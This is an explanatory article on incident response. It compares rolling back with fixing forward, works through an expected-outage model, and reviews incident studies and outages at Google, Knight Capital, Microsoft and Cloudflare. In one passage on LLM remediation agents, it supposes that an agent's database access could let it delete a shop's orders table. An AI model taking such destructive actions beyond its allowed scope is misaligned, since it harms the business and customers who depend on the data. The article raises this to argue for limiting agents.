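# Rolling back first, and limiting remediation agents to reversible actions

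## What a rollback is and what an incident responder can do

A rollback returns the code, configuration or data of a running service to an earlier state that worked. Engineers use it mostly when a new software version turns out to be faulty, and many operations teams follow a rule of rolling back first and looking for the fault afterwards. Being able to undo changes also matters now that AI agents have begun to repair the production systems that customers depend on, because an agent that can take only reversible steps should, in principle, do limited harm. How well either approach works depends on which changes a team can undo.

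### One bad release

A small web shop, for example, runs identical copies of its program on three servers. A load balancer spreads customers' requests among them, and all three read and write one database of products and orders. When the team changes the checkout page, it builds the new code into a package, adds settings such as the address of the database, and then deploys the result, which means installing it on the three servers in place of the old version.

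The new version passed its tests, but real customers send combinations that the tests did not include, and within minutes it returns an error for one request in five. An alert on the error rate pages the engineer on call, the person whose turn it is to respond. *Incident Management Guide*, a primer on Google's practice by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, recommends alerts like this, which measure what customers experience rather than how the system behaves internally. The drawback is that the engineer learns that checkouts are failing but not why.

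The shop now has an incident, which is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running service that needs a response. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, uses a slightly broader definition. According to O'Reilly's *Practical IT Service Management*, it also includes a failed component that has not yet affected the service, such as one disk of a mirrored pair.

The engineer has two jobs: mitigation, which means ending or reducing the harm to customers, and finding the cause. *Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto and Walcer, 2022) compares mitigation to putting a bucket under a leaking roof before climbing up to look for the hole. Google's *Incident Response* lists four steps in order: assess the impact, mitigate it, analyse the root cause, and, after the incident, fix that cause and write a review.

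A 2017 incident shows how mitigating a problem differs from finding its cause. A bug in a new version of the software for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, made devices fetch certain files about 50 times as often as intended, which exceeded a server limit. A developer noticed the extra traffic and stopped the release at 25% of users. The team then blamed a different, known bug, obtained a higher limit and resumed the release. Errors returned when it had reached half the users, and a second increase seemed to fix them. When the release reached everyone on a Saturday, half of users' requests failed over the weekend, until a third increase ended the outage. By Google's own account, the mitigation worked all three times, but the trouble kept returning because nobody had yet found the cause.

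### Going back or fixing forward

In the shop, the errors began when the release went out. That is enough to suggest two ways of stopping them.

The engineer can roll back, which here means reinstalling the version that ran on Tuesday morning. This requires a known-good state, a version or configuration that has already run in production without the fault. Microsoft, in its guidance on failed deployments, defines "last known good" as the last healthy state before the deployment began, and warns that this may not be the previous version of the application. If Monday's release was already losing orders and Tuesday's only made it worse, the engineer would need to return to last week's version.

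Or she can fix forward (many engineers say "roll forward"), which means leaving the new version in place, finding the defect, and deploying another change that repairs it. Microsoft considers this the right choice in some cases where the repair takes little effort. But the repair is new code and has to pass the usual checks in less time. Some teams have to fix forward because their deployment process cannot restore an old version. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes such a case, in which engineers have to patch the program during the outage, and concludes that this will almost certainly prolong the harm to users.

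The shop's engineer rolls back. Four minutes later the error rate is normal, and for customers the incident is over, although nobody yet knows what was wrong. The next morning the team finds that the new code crashed on discount codes and had also recorded the delivery charge on about forty successful orders at a hundred times the right amount.

She could have turned off the new checkout without a rollback if the team had put it behind a feature flag. A feature flag is a setting that switches one part of a program on or off while the rest keeps running. AWS's *Implement change*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends flags partly for this reason. The usual mitigations differ mainly in what they change.

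| Action | What it changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The version of the code or configuration that runs | Stored data, unless the team restores that as well |
| Turning off a feature flag | One setting | The new version, with the feature inactive |
| Restart | The contents of the program's working memory | Code, configuration and stored data |
| Moving traffic | The servers or region that receive requests | The faulty servers, which are still faulty |
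| Adding capacity | The number of copies that share the load | The version that each copy runs |
| Failing over to a replica | Which copy of the database serves the program | The program, and any bad data the replica has already copied |

Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, calls most of these actions generic because a responder can use them without fully understanding the outage. Mace's list also includes blocking a harmful user and serving a reduced version of the site. Some diagnosis is still necessary. In Mace's example, an engineer moves traffic out of a region that a release has broken, but the next region receives the same release half an hour later. A restart would not have helped the shop, because the same faulty code would have started again. Adding three servers would have cost more and produced the same errors.

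### Code, configuration and stored data

The rollback ended the errors but left the forty wrong delivery charges in the database. To see why, it helps to distinguish three things a change can affect: the code, the configuration (settings the code reads, such as addresses, limits and flags) and the stored data.

Code and configuration are easy to roll back because running them does not alter them, so a team can keep every old copy and use it again. *Build, release, run*, part of the Twelve-Factor App's conventions for web applications, treats a release as the built code together with its configuration, so rolling back a release restores both. The deployment tool Capistrano, which it cites, stores each release in its own directory and keeps a pointer to the current one. To roll back, Capistrano moves the pointer to an earlier release.

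One exception is when an old configuration contains a password that the team has since replaced. The old version will start and then fail to reach its database. Microsoft lists keys and secrets among the things a team has to keep consistent when it rolls back.

Stored data is different because customers change it all the time. The shop's copy of its database from Tuesday noon has no wrong delivery charges, but it also lacks every order placed that afternoon, including the correct ones. No saved copy has the afternoon's good orders without the bad charges, so redeploying an old copy cannot fix the data. Somebody has to find the forty orders and correct them, one by one or with a script. If the release had removed a column from the database, the old code might not have run at all.

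Some data can be rolled back like code. Mace counts data rollback among the generic mitigations and thinks it is most useful for services with a lot of content, particularly those that build their data in a pipeline. For example, a team generates a search index from other sources and customers never write to it, so the team can safely go back to yesterday's index.

### Releases that keep the old version running

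A team can also keep the old version running during a deployment. In a canary release, the new version first goes to a small share of machines or users, and the team compares the two groups before going further. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic causes errors in 1% of requests overall. That 1% is easy to miss among ordinary errors, so the monitoring has to count each version's errors separately. If the new version does badly, *Canary Release* (2014) recommends routing its users back to the old one.

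A blue-green release uses two complete environments. One serves customers while the team installs and tests the new version in the other, and then a router sends all traffic to the new version. *Blue Green Deployment* (2010) explains that the team can return to the old version by switching the router again, and that the two environments swap roles with every release. This takes about twice as many machines. Microsoft calls the switch back a "fallback" and reserves "rollback" for reverting systems that have already changed, but the effect on the customer is the same.

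Stored data is a problem for both methods. If both versions share a database, a canary with 5% of the traffic can still write wrong delivery charges into it. If each environment has its own database, the old database lacks the orders customers placed while the new environment was live, unless the team arranged to send transactions to both.

### How Kubernetes rolls back

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs on a group of machines. Each program is packed with the files it needs in a container, which starts from a stored package called an image. Kubernetes runs containers in units called Pods. In the simplest case, each Pod runs one copy of the program, so the web shop would have three Pods.

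Operators give Kubernetes a desired state, for instance "three Pods running version 1.16.1", rather than a sequence of steps. Programs called controllers keep comparing the desired state with the current state and act on any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off to bring a room closer to a set temperature.

Kubernetes stores the desired state of a service like the shop in an object called a Deployment. In an example from Kubernetes' *Deployments*, an operator updating three Pods of the web server nginx mistypes the new version as 1.161. Kubernetes starts one new Pod, which cannot download its image because that version does not exist. The controller then stops adding new Pods, because by default it may leave no more than a quarter of the desired number unavailable, and the three old Pods keep serving customers. After a deadline,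 ten minutes in the example, Kubernetes reports that the rollout has stalled and takes no further action.

The operator ends this with `kubectl rollout undo`, a command in Kubernetes' command-line tool, kubectl. The command uses revisions, which are saved copies of the Pod template, the part of the desired state that specifies each Pod's image and settings. By default it goes back one revision. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout undo*, the operator can also choose an older revision or do a dry run, which changes nothing. In the nginx example, the command puts the template from revision 2 back into the desired state, and the controller removes the stuck Pod. The restored state then appears in the history as revision 4, because a rollback is mechanically a new deployment with old content.

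A Kubernetes rollback restores only the Pod template, so a change in the number of Pods stays in force. Many teams keep settings in a separate object, which Kubernetes' *ConfigMaps* describes as a way to decouple configuration from images. If someone has edited that object in place, undoing the rollout brings back the old code with the new settings. A rollback also doesn't restore the contents of a database, which are outside the template. The old revisions must still exist for a rollback to work. Kubernetes keeps ten by default, and an operator who sets that number to zero cannot roll back.

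Kubernetes might not have caught the shop's bad release either. The mistyped image was easy to detect because it never started, but the faulty checkout started normally and failed on some requests. Unless the team had written a health check that exercised the checkout, Kubernetes would have replaced all three Pods and reported success. Teams use extra automation to catch such failures. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* advises them to define failure conditions in advance and have the deployment system roll back automatically when one occurs. Microsoft is more cautious and recommends automatic rollback only after teams have tested their pipeline thoroughly and regularly.

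### Remediation agents

That kind of automation follows a prewritten rule, such as restoring the previous version if the error rate passes a set value. A remediation agent is a system built on a language model that diagnoses incidents and carries out repairs through software tools, choosing its actions as it goes instead of following a fixed rule. The model receives an alert and reads telemetry, meaning the measurements, logs and request records that a running system produces. It then issues a command through one of its tools and uses the output to choose the next command, until it judges the service healthy or gives up. This goes further than the automation that Crume and colleagues recommend, which only suggests mitigations for the on-call engineer to carry out.

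In the web shop, an agent might see that the errors began at the time of the deployment, look up the rollout history and run `kubectl rollout undo`, much as the engineer did. It might also notice the forty wrong delivery charges and correct them with a database command. Depending on its permissions, the same access could let it delete the orders table.

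## Why the rule is to roll back first

The web shop's engineer rolled back the new checkout before she knew what was wrong with it. This is standard practice at Google. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017), a reliability engineer there, writes that a team that finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release should roll back first and investigate second. Hilton sums up the attitude as "rollbacks are normal". Google's engineers have seen releases cause many outages, and they now assume that any new release may contain a bug.

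### The reasons for the rule

Hilton generally advises against writing a quick patch, even though it is tempting for many bugs. The main reason is that developers write such patches under pressure, with a manager at the desk asking when the fix will be out and another thousand users seeing errors every minute. People in that position make mistakes in coding, testing or deployment. According to Hilton, Google has many times seen a hasty fix leave the original problem in place or make things worse.

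*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, measured how often fixes were wrong for bugs that surfaced after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong and affected users. Of the fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, 39% were wrong. Developers who had never touched the files involved wrote 27% of the wrong fixes. Patching an operating system is quite different from patching a web shop, but the last figure should worry any team whose on-call engineer has to repair someone else's code.

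Even a patch that works takes the service further from its known-good state. The patched build hasn't been through the usual testing, and fixing the first bug may expose others that it was hiding.

Responders can also roll back a release because they suspect it caused the outage, without diagnosing how. The cause can be several steps removed from the symptoms. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a program has badly chosen settings for reclaiming unused memory. Under load it runs short of processor time, so requests take longer and pile up. The waiting requests use memory that the cache needed, so more lookups go to the servers behind it, and those servers run out of capacity too. Responders are unlikely to work this out during the outage, but if a release introduced the bad settings, they can restore the old ones. Mace wants teams to judge themselves on the time to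 mitigate an incident rather than the time to fix it, since building a general-purpose mitigation is much easier than learning to diagnose faster.

### Blame and practice

The rule works only if people are willing to ask for a rollback. Hilton writes that nobody at Google treats such a request as an attack on the releasing team or the author of the bug. Nobody asks why an engineer rolled a change back, either, as long as the record of the rollback describes the problem. An engineer who expects an argument will wait for better proof, and users will see errors while she waits. Some rollbacks made on reasonable suspicion will turn out to have been unnecessary, and blaming people for those would soon make engineers wait for proof again.

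A team can avoid blaming people for failures and still keep track of whose changes caused them. *Development and Deployment at Facebook*, by Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, describes how Facebook treated failures as a chance to improve rather than to assign blame. Its release engineers still kept a private score for each developer, called "push karma", and looked harder at code from people whose changes had often caused trouble.

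People may also hesitate because they don't trust the tool. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that engineers put off using new procedures because they feared making an incident worse. The company trained many groups, some more than once, with the message "Just roll back!", and found that people needed to use the tools often to become comfortable with them. Hilton suggests that a team that has not rolled back for a few weeks should do so for practice, while the current release is healthy. If the rollback fails, the team can return to the current release and find out why without an outage.

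The rule also affects other teams, because a service they depend on may roll back with little warning. Hilton suggests that teams assume any service could roll back by one version. A team that needs a feature from version 5 of another service would then wait until version 6 is out before relying on that feature.

### A model of the choice

A little arithmetic gives an idea of how strong the case is. Let r be the time a rollback takes, p the chance that it ends the incident, and F the expected time to fix forward. A team that fixes forward at once expects an outage of length F. A team that rolls back first always spends r, and with probability 1 − p the rollback fails and it has to spend F as well. Its expected outage is

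r + (1 − p)F,

which is shorter than F when r < pF.

Suppose, for illustration, that r = 10 minutes, p = 0.8 and F = 75 minutes. F could be 75 if each attempt at a fix takes an hour and one in five fails, so that the team needs 1.25 attempts on average. Rolling back first then gives an expected outage of 10 + 0.2 × 75 = 25 minutes, compared with 75 for fixing forward. The break-even value of p is 10/75, or about 13%, so the rollback would be worth trying even if it failed six times out of seven, which is why a suspicion is enough to act on.

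The same condition follows from a result about repairing machines. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Breese and Heckerman (2013) consider devices, such as a printer that will not print, and assume that exactly one component is faulty and that the cost of a repair does not depend on what has already been tried. The plan with the lowest average cost is then to try repairs in order of their chance of success divided by their cost, highest first. They also allow for a service call, which repairs any fault for a fixed charge. If we treat fixing forward as the service call, its ratio is 1/F and the rollback's is p/r. The rollback should come first if p/r > 1/F, which is equivalent to r < pF.

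Those assumptions don't always hold in production. An outage can have two causes, a failed rollback can slow the later fix, and r isn't always known in advance. Google's *An update on Sunday's service disruption* describes an outage in which engineers quickly identified why the network was congested, but the congestion slowed their efforts to restore the correct configuration.

Google also called in extra people during that outage to work on the restoration in parallel. If a second team starts on the fix while the first one rolls back, a failed rollback no longer delays the fix. The expected outage is then pr + (1 − p)F, or 23 minutes with the numbers above, which saves only two minutes. The break-even changes more, because a harmless rollback is now worth trying whenever r < F, however unlikely it is to work. This approach takes up a second team's time, and the two teams have to avoid changing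 the same thing at once.

### Harmful rollbacks and the severity of the outage

So far we have assumed that a failed rollback only wastes time. Some rollbacks also do damage, for instance when the old code mishandles data that the new code has written. Let h be the chance of this and H the damage, measured in equivalent minutes of outage. The expected loss from rolling back first is then r + (1 − p)F + hH, and rolling back first is the better choice when r + hH < pF.

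With the same illustrative numbers, hH has to stay below 50 minutes. A 2% chance of causing eight more hours of outage adds about 10 minutes, so the team should still roll back. But if the damage would be lost orders that the shop considers as bad as a week of downtime, a 0.5% chance is enough to make rolling back the worse choice. Most exceptions to the rule are like this, with harm that is unlikely but severe. The old version might corrupt customers' data, for example, or reopen a security hole that attackers already know about. After some changes to a database's structure, the old code cannot run at all, so p is also close to zero.

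*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, also concludes that the riskiness of a mitigation should scale with the severity of the outage. Google learned this from a worldwide YouTube outage in 2016. Engineers had changed the configuration of YouTube's cache everywhere at once, fairly sure that nothing bad would happen, and the site could no longer serve videos properly. The responders tried a risky load-shedding procedure, refusing some requests so that the servers could cope with the rest. Instead of ending the outage, it set off a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part brings down others. The paper gives the length of the outage as fifteen minutes in one place and thirteen in another. If everything is broken, a team can reasonably decide to bypass its standard procedures, but the paper also concludes that an outage is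 a bad time to try a risky recovery procedure for the first time.

Including severity in the model leads to the same conclusion. Let s be the share of requests that fail, and measure H in minutes of total outage. Rolling back first then saves the equivalent of s(pF − r) minutes of total outage, so it is worthwhile only if hH is smaller than that. The limit is still 50 minutes in a total outage, but it falls to 10 minutes in the web shop, where one request in five fails. For a bug that breaks one request in a thousand, the limit is three seconds, so almost any risk of serious harm is too much.

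All of this is consistent with the rollback rule, because Hilton requires rollbacks to be easy and people to be able to trust that they are low-risk. In the model, that means keeping h small through testing and practice. Hilton also advises against patching most strongly when users can see the bug or it causes serious internal problems, so patching a trivial bug can still be acceptable.

### The case for fixing forward

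Plenty of experienced engineers disagree with the rule. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *CI/CD with Robert Erez* (2026), Erez, a principal engineer at Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, advises teams to roll forward, never backwards. If version 2 fails, they should ship version 3 with the fix. John Vincent argued in 2011 that rolling back is typically riskier than rolling forward, and called rollbacks a myth.

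Bird (2011), in *Rolling Forward and Other Deployment Myths*, called Vincent's position irresponsible. Bird worked on systems that handle thousands of transactions a second and connect to hundreds of other companies, where even a slight slowdown is serious. Bird also noted that advocates of continuous deployment still roll back when they find problems, and cited James Hamilton, an engineer at Microsoft and later Amazon, who called reverting a "rip cord" that every deployment should have. This is a good argument for always having a rollback available. Whether to use it first is a separate question, on which advocates of fixing forward have better arguments than Vincent's slogan.

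**Fixes can be fast.** Under continuous deployment, a team tests small changes automatically and releases them to production, sometimes many times a day. *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (Parnin, Helms and colleagues, 2017) reports on a 2015 meeting of ten companies that worked this way or were moving towards it, including Facebook, Google and Netflix. In traditional estimates, which go back to Barry Boehm in 1981, the cost of a fix rose tenfold with each phase of development, but at these companies a developer might deploy two days' work and hear about a defect the next day, with the code still fresh in mind. Small releases also leave fewer changes that could have caused the defect. O'Reilly's *Rolling back or rolling forward?* concludes that, for such teams, fixing a problem might be just as fast as rolling back.

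In the model, this is an argument that F is small. If F is 15 minutes instead of 75, rolling back first takes 13 minutes on average, which is hardly an improvement, and it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 67%. A small risk of harm would then be enough to favour the fix. But a quick pipeline usually makes rollbacks quicker too. If r falls to 3 minutes, rolling back first takes 6 minutes on average, against 15 for the fix. A faster pipeline doesn't shorten the time somebody needs to find the fault and write the repair.

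Fixing forward also requires the right developer to be available. In 2013, Facebook required every engineer with code in a release to be online while it went out. Feitelson and colleagues write that if an engineer was missing from a daily release, Facebook removed their change. Few companies are so strict. In *Fixing backward*, Jos Visser describes a well-known, less strict website whose engineers had always fixed forward for a decade. As the site grew, builds and deployments slowed down, and finding the right developer became difficult too. Release day began at nine in the morning with more than a dozen people in a room and usually ran well into the evening.

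One week when Visser was in charge of the release, errors rose as soon as it started. The cause was a few lines of Python, but the right fix was not obvious, and the people who had written them were asleep nine time zones away. Visser rolled back, for the first time in the site's history. Colleagues were outraged, because the release contained many people's work and the next one was a week away, and vice presidents got involved. Over time, though, rolling back became the default, since nobody wanted to return to the old release days. This is one engineer's recollection, but it is easy to see why the habit of not rolling back didn't last, since F is at least eight hours if a fix has to wait that long for the code's author to wake up.

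AI coding tools write a patch in minutes, but writing the patch may not be the slow part of a fix. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have sped up the writing of code and moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey and had an interest in that result. Erez expects pipelines to get slower, because waiting isn't a problem for an agent and teams will want more thorough tests of the code it writes. That would make F longer for any fix that goes through the normal pipeline.

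**Rolling back code doesn't undo its changes to stored data.** Dan McKinley illustrates this with a few lines of Python in *You can't have a rollback button*. Version 1 of a program reads a number from a cache and goes to the database if the cache is empty. Version 2 writes the letter x into the cache where the number should be, and crashes. Rolling back doesn't help, because version 1 reads the same x and crashes too. McKinley repairs the program with new code that recognises the bad entry and fetches the number again. Teller's *Why software only moves forward* describes a case that is harder to clean up, where customers have already paid by a method the old code doesn't recognise.

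McKinley is right that a rollback cannot fix this. In the model, such cases lower p and can raise h. They would have to be very common to bring p down to 13% across all incidents, but a team doesn't have to rely on the average. If it knows that a release will write data in a new form, it can decide before deploying not to roll it back. In McKinley's own example, though, the database still held the right number, so the team could have rolled back and then emptied the cache.

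McKinley adds that a rollback button makes developers careless, because they believe they can quickly reverse any mistake. The model leaves this out because it starts after the incident has begun. If McKinley is right, the button causes some of the incidents it is later used to end, but the essay gives no data on how many. McKinley still accepts a complete rollback as a last resort.

**Rollbacks remove good changes too**, because a release often contains several people's work and going back undoes all of it. Hall adds in *The two big dangers of rolling back* that a rollback blocks later work. If a team goes back from version 1.2.4 to 1.2.3, nobody can release anything new until someone removes the bug, and then all the waiting changes go out in quick succession. In *Roll with the changes*, Hall suggests undoing the faulty change in the version control system, which stores the history of the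 code, and releasing the result as 1.2.5, so that everyone else can carry on as usual.

Hall calls this rolling forward, but it has most of the advantages of a rollback. The team doesn't have to write new code under pressure or understand the bug, only know which change contained it. At Facebook this was the typical form of rollback, and going back to an entire earlier version was much rarer. But the team has to build and test a new version during the outage. If that raises r from 10 minutes to 30, the expected outage goes from 25 minutes to 45. And if the release had other changes in it, the new build is a combination that has never run in production. A team can avoid the delay by redeploying the old version at once and preparing Hall's version afterwards.

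Octopus Deploy objects in particular to automatic rollbacks, because they may remove the conditions that produced a fault before the team can learn from it. The company also notes that whatever stopped a deployment, such as an expired password, can stop the rollback too, and that an old version may never have run with the current database. These last two problems lower p and raise h. The company recommends that a person supervise any return to an older version.

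Losing evidence in a rollback adds little to the expected outage. It slows the investigation, but this prolongs the outage only if the rollback fails. If the fix then takes 30 minutes longer, the expected outage rises from 25 minutes to 31, still far below 75. The team can also take one faulty server out of service before rolling back the others, and study it later. The larger danger is that the team stops investigating once the errors are gone, and the problem returns, as it did with Google Home.

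**Turning off a feature flag may be better than rolling back or fixing forward.** McKinley and Erez both want teams to put new features behind flags, and Facebook did so on a large scale. According to Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale*, engineers who found a problem could switch off the feature instead of reverting or fixing forward. Flags also shorten the expected outage in the model. Suppose that turning off a flag takes one minute and ends half of all incidents, all of which a rollback would also have ended. Trying the flag first, then the rollback, then a fix gives an expected outage of 21 minutes instead of 25. The flag helps only if the faulty code is behind it, and Erez warns that teams keep adding flags without removing the old ones.

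## How often rollbacks end incidents, and when they make them worse

Rollbacks ended 34 of 152 serious incidents (22.4%) in Microsoft Teams, according to *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty, Bansal and Nath, 2022). The study used the engineers' written review of each incident to classify its cause and the step that restored the service. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used the 2022 study's mix of causes to choose the faults for a test of AI agents.

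Bugs in code caused 27.0% of the Teams incidents and bugs in configuration 12.5%, or 39.5% together. The rest came from infrastructure, failed deployments, databases and networks, authentication, and other services that Teams depends on. Only 21.1% of incidents ended with a fix to code or configuration, so responders must often have restored the service without repairing the bug. Satarin (2023), in slides summarising the paper, adds that manual fixes took significantly longer than rollbacks. Of the 19 incidents caused by configuration bugs, nine ended with a rollback and four with a configuration fix.

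Two newer studies cover Microsoft services that run AI models. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed severe incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI up to February 2024, but company policy kept them from publishing how many there were. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that serves large language models (LLMs). Most of the categories in the two studies correspond, but only roughly.

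| What ended the incident | Microsoft Teams | Generative AI services | LLM serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% | No separate category |
| Fix to code or configuration | 21.1% | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| Added capacity, restart or moved traffic | 21.1% | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| Improvised measures | 11.8% | 22.4% | No separate category |
| Action by an outside party | 15.8% | 10.0% | No separate category |
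| No action, or the service recovered by itself | 7.9% | 19.7% | 48.1% |

In the one remaining LLM-serving incident, engineers deleted a deployment.

Fixes ended about as many incidents as rollbacks did in Teams, and more in the generative AI services. This comparison overstates the case for fixing forward, because Chen and colleagues count turning off a feature or raising a limit as a configuration fix, and neither requires anyone to write a repair under pressure. Ranganathan and colleagues may also have counted some rollbacks as fixes, since they define a hotfix as any manual change to code or configuration. Rollbacks would have done little for many of the incidents they studied, because about 60% were failures in the software that runs the models, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources during a period of rapid growth.

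Even when a software bug is the cause, rollback isn't the usual remedy. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), Liu, Lu and colleagues examined 112 severe incidents caused by software bugs in Microsoft's Azure cloud over six months of 2018. Engineers patched the code in 44% of them and ended the other 56% by rolling back, repairing data, or changing the environment, such as by restarting a process or moving work elsewhere. Environment changes were the most common of these three, so rollbacks must have ended less than half of that 56%, or under 28% of all the incidents.

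### What the counts leave out

None of these studies reports how many rollbacks failed. Ranganathan and colleagues, for instance, categorized each incident by the first action that worked, so if a team rolled back, saw no improvement and then added servers, they would have counted the incident under capacity.

The model in the previous section depends on p, the chance that a rollback ends the incident. The Teams figure of 22.4% is successful rollbacks as a share of all incidents, including those with nothing to roll back. From this data, p could be anywhere from 22%, if responders tried a rollback every time, to 100%, if they tried it only in the 34 cases where it worked.

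The samples also leave out easy incidents. The essay *Keep incidents boring* estimates that waiting or rolling back a recent change ends 99 in 100 incidents. In the studies, the two together ended 30% of incidents in Teams and 35% in the generative AI services. The essay's number is a practitioner's impression, but the share among all incidents is probably higher than in these samples. Ghosh and colleagues included only high-severity incidents, and dropped about 35% of incidents because the written review was incomplete. A bad release that an engineer rolls back in five minutes may never become severe enough to be included.

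Classification is another problem. For comparison, Chen and colleagues took an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services and found that improvised measures ended 54.7% of them, against 11.8% in the Teams study. Engineers at the same company are unlikely to work so differently from one service to the next. More likely, the researchers defined "improvised" differently, which would also affect the share of incidents counted as ended by rollbacks.

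The counts also can't be used to judge whether the responders chose well. Rollbacks were faster than fixes in Teams, but responders tend to roll back when a recent change seems the obvious cause, which leaves the harder incidents for fixes. Some of the difference in speed therefore comes from how hard the incidents were rather than from the method.

*Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) is a smaller study with more detail on responders' choices. It covers 30 incidents, half from interviews with eight engineers and half from public reports. Ten of the 30 began with a deployment. Responders ended four of those by rolling back, five by deploying a fix, and one by adding capacity. In one of the five, they noticed that a configuration change coincided with the start of a memory leak, but couldn't see how it would cause one. They left the change in place and spent several hours with memory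 analysis tools. Afterwards they wished they had rolled back, which would have ended the incident and given them information about the cause. Under Hilton's rule, they would have acted on their suspicion and rolled back the change.

A fifth rollback followed a change to a database setup. Only one of the five was just a return to the previous version. In the other four, responders also had to delete log files, clear caches, add capacity or switch features back on.

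### Old code in new surroundings

Mace warns that far too many teams think their rollbacks are safe and discover during an outage that they aren't. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, discovered this on 1 August 2012, in an incident that cost it more than $460 million and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission described in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

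In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that carried the flag worked properly on seven servers and activated Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, which triggered the old code on those servers as it had on the eighth. Over 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

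It was reasonable to suspect the new release, and following the rollback rule would have led to the same step. But the old code had been harmless only because nobody set the flag, and Knight restored it while orders still had the flag set. Comparing the servers would have helped, because the faulty server was the one without the change. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

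Sillito and Kutomi describe less damaging cases of the same problem. One team accidentally deployed twelve-month-old configurations, and several services that depended on them failed. In another incident, responders rolled back a configuration defect, which left a combination of settings that nobody had tested. The settings were incompatible and caused a further failure.

Sometimes a rollback only appears to fail. In a third incident, the responder correctly suspected that a new release was writing bad entries to a cache, and started to roll the release back. The bad entries stayed in the cache, so the old version produced errors too, much as in McKinley's example with the letter x. The responder wasn't confident enough to ignore the errors, so they abandoned the rollback. The team later deployed a fix.

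The longer ago a version last ran, the more its environment has probably changed. Rolling back one release after ten minutes is therefore much safer than rolling back to a version that last ran a year ago, even if both count as known-good.

### Two slow returns to a good configuration

Azure Front Door is Microsoft's worldwide network of servers that receive requests for its customers' websites and pass them on. Cloudflare runs a similar network. Both networks had large outages in the autumn of 2025, less than three weeks apart, and each company fixed its outage by restoring the last configuration known to be good. The Azure times below come from Pingoru's *StatusCast incident* (2025) and InfoQ (2025), and the Cloudflare times come from ilert's *Postmortem Library*.

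| Event (times in UTC) | Azure Front Door, 29 October | Cloudflare, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Failures begin | 15:45 | 11:20 |
| Engineers stop the bad configuration from spreading | 17:30 | 14:24 |
| Good configuration starts to go out | 17:40 | Between 14:24 and 14:30 |
| Service is back to normal | 00:05 the next day | 17:06 |

Microsoft started its rollback within two hours but needed almost six and a half more hours to finish it. According to status updates relayed in Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025), Microsoft first expected the good configuration to be deployed within 30 minutes. At 19:24 UTC, it expected to need up to four more hours because it was still recovering servers.

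*Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, an analysis on a personal website, attributes the failure to incompatible configuration data that different versions of Microsoft's management software produced when processing customers' settings. The servers that received the data passed their health checks and crashed only later, during background cleanup. According to the analysis, engineers had to edit the last-known-good snapshot by hand before they could use it, and the servers then took four hours to reload their configuration data.

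If so, the faulty data had probably got into the snapshot. A system usually labels a configuration "good" because it passed a check. If a fault shows up only after the check, the system may save the faulty configuration as its new known-good state, and restoring it would bring the outage back. One precaution is to keep several older states and wait longer before trusting a new one. But Azure Front Door customers change their settings all the time, and restoring an older snapshot would undo more of those changes. In this respect, their configuration is more like the web shop's orders than its code.

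After the outage, Microsoft blocked configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. It now considers about ten minutes a practical target for automatically returning to the last known good configuration.

During Cloudflare's outage, engineers took three hours to work out that a file was the problem, but distributing a good version took only about six minutes. At 11:05, fifteen minutes before the failures began, Cloudflare had changed the access controls on a database. The database cluster then generated a malformed version of a file that Cloudflare's servers use to detect bots. Converge Digest explains that only part of the cluster had the change, so the errors came and went. This made engineers suspect an attack, and Cloudflare's status page going down for an unrelated reason seemed to confirm it.

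At 13:05 the engineers reduced the harm by moving two services back to an earlier version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic. Core traffic recovered by 14:30, after they found and replaced the bad file. That was three hours and ten minutes after the first failures by ilert's timeline, but Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan to prevent similar outages, reports that the significant failures lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

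A rule to roll back whatever looks suspicious doesn't help much when responders suspect an outside attacker. In the model, r has to include the time spent finding out what to roll back, which at Cloudflare was nearly all of r.

Cloudflare has since changed its software so that a service falls back to the last known good configuration where possible, without anyone having to diagnose the problem first. This requires the server to detect that a new configuration is bad, and the delayed crashes at Azure would have been much harder to detect than a malformed file.

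### Restarts and overload

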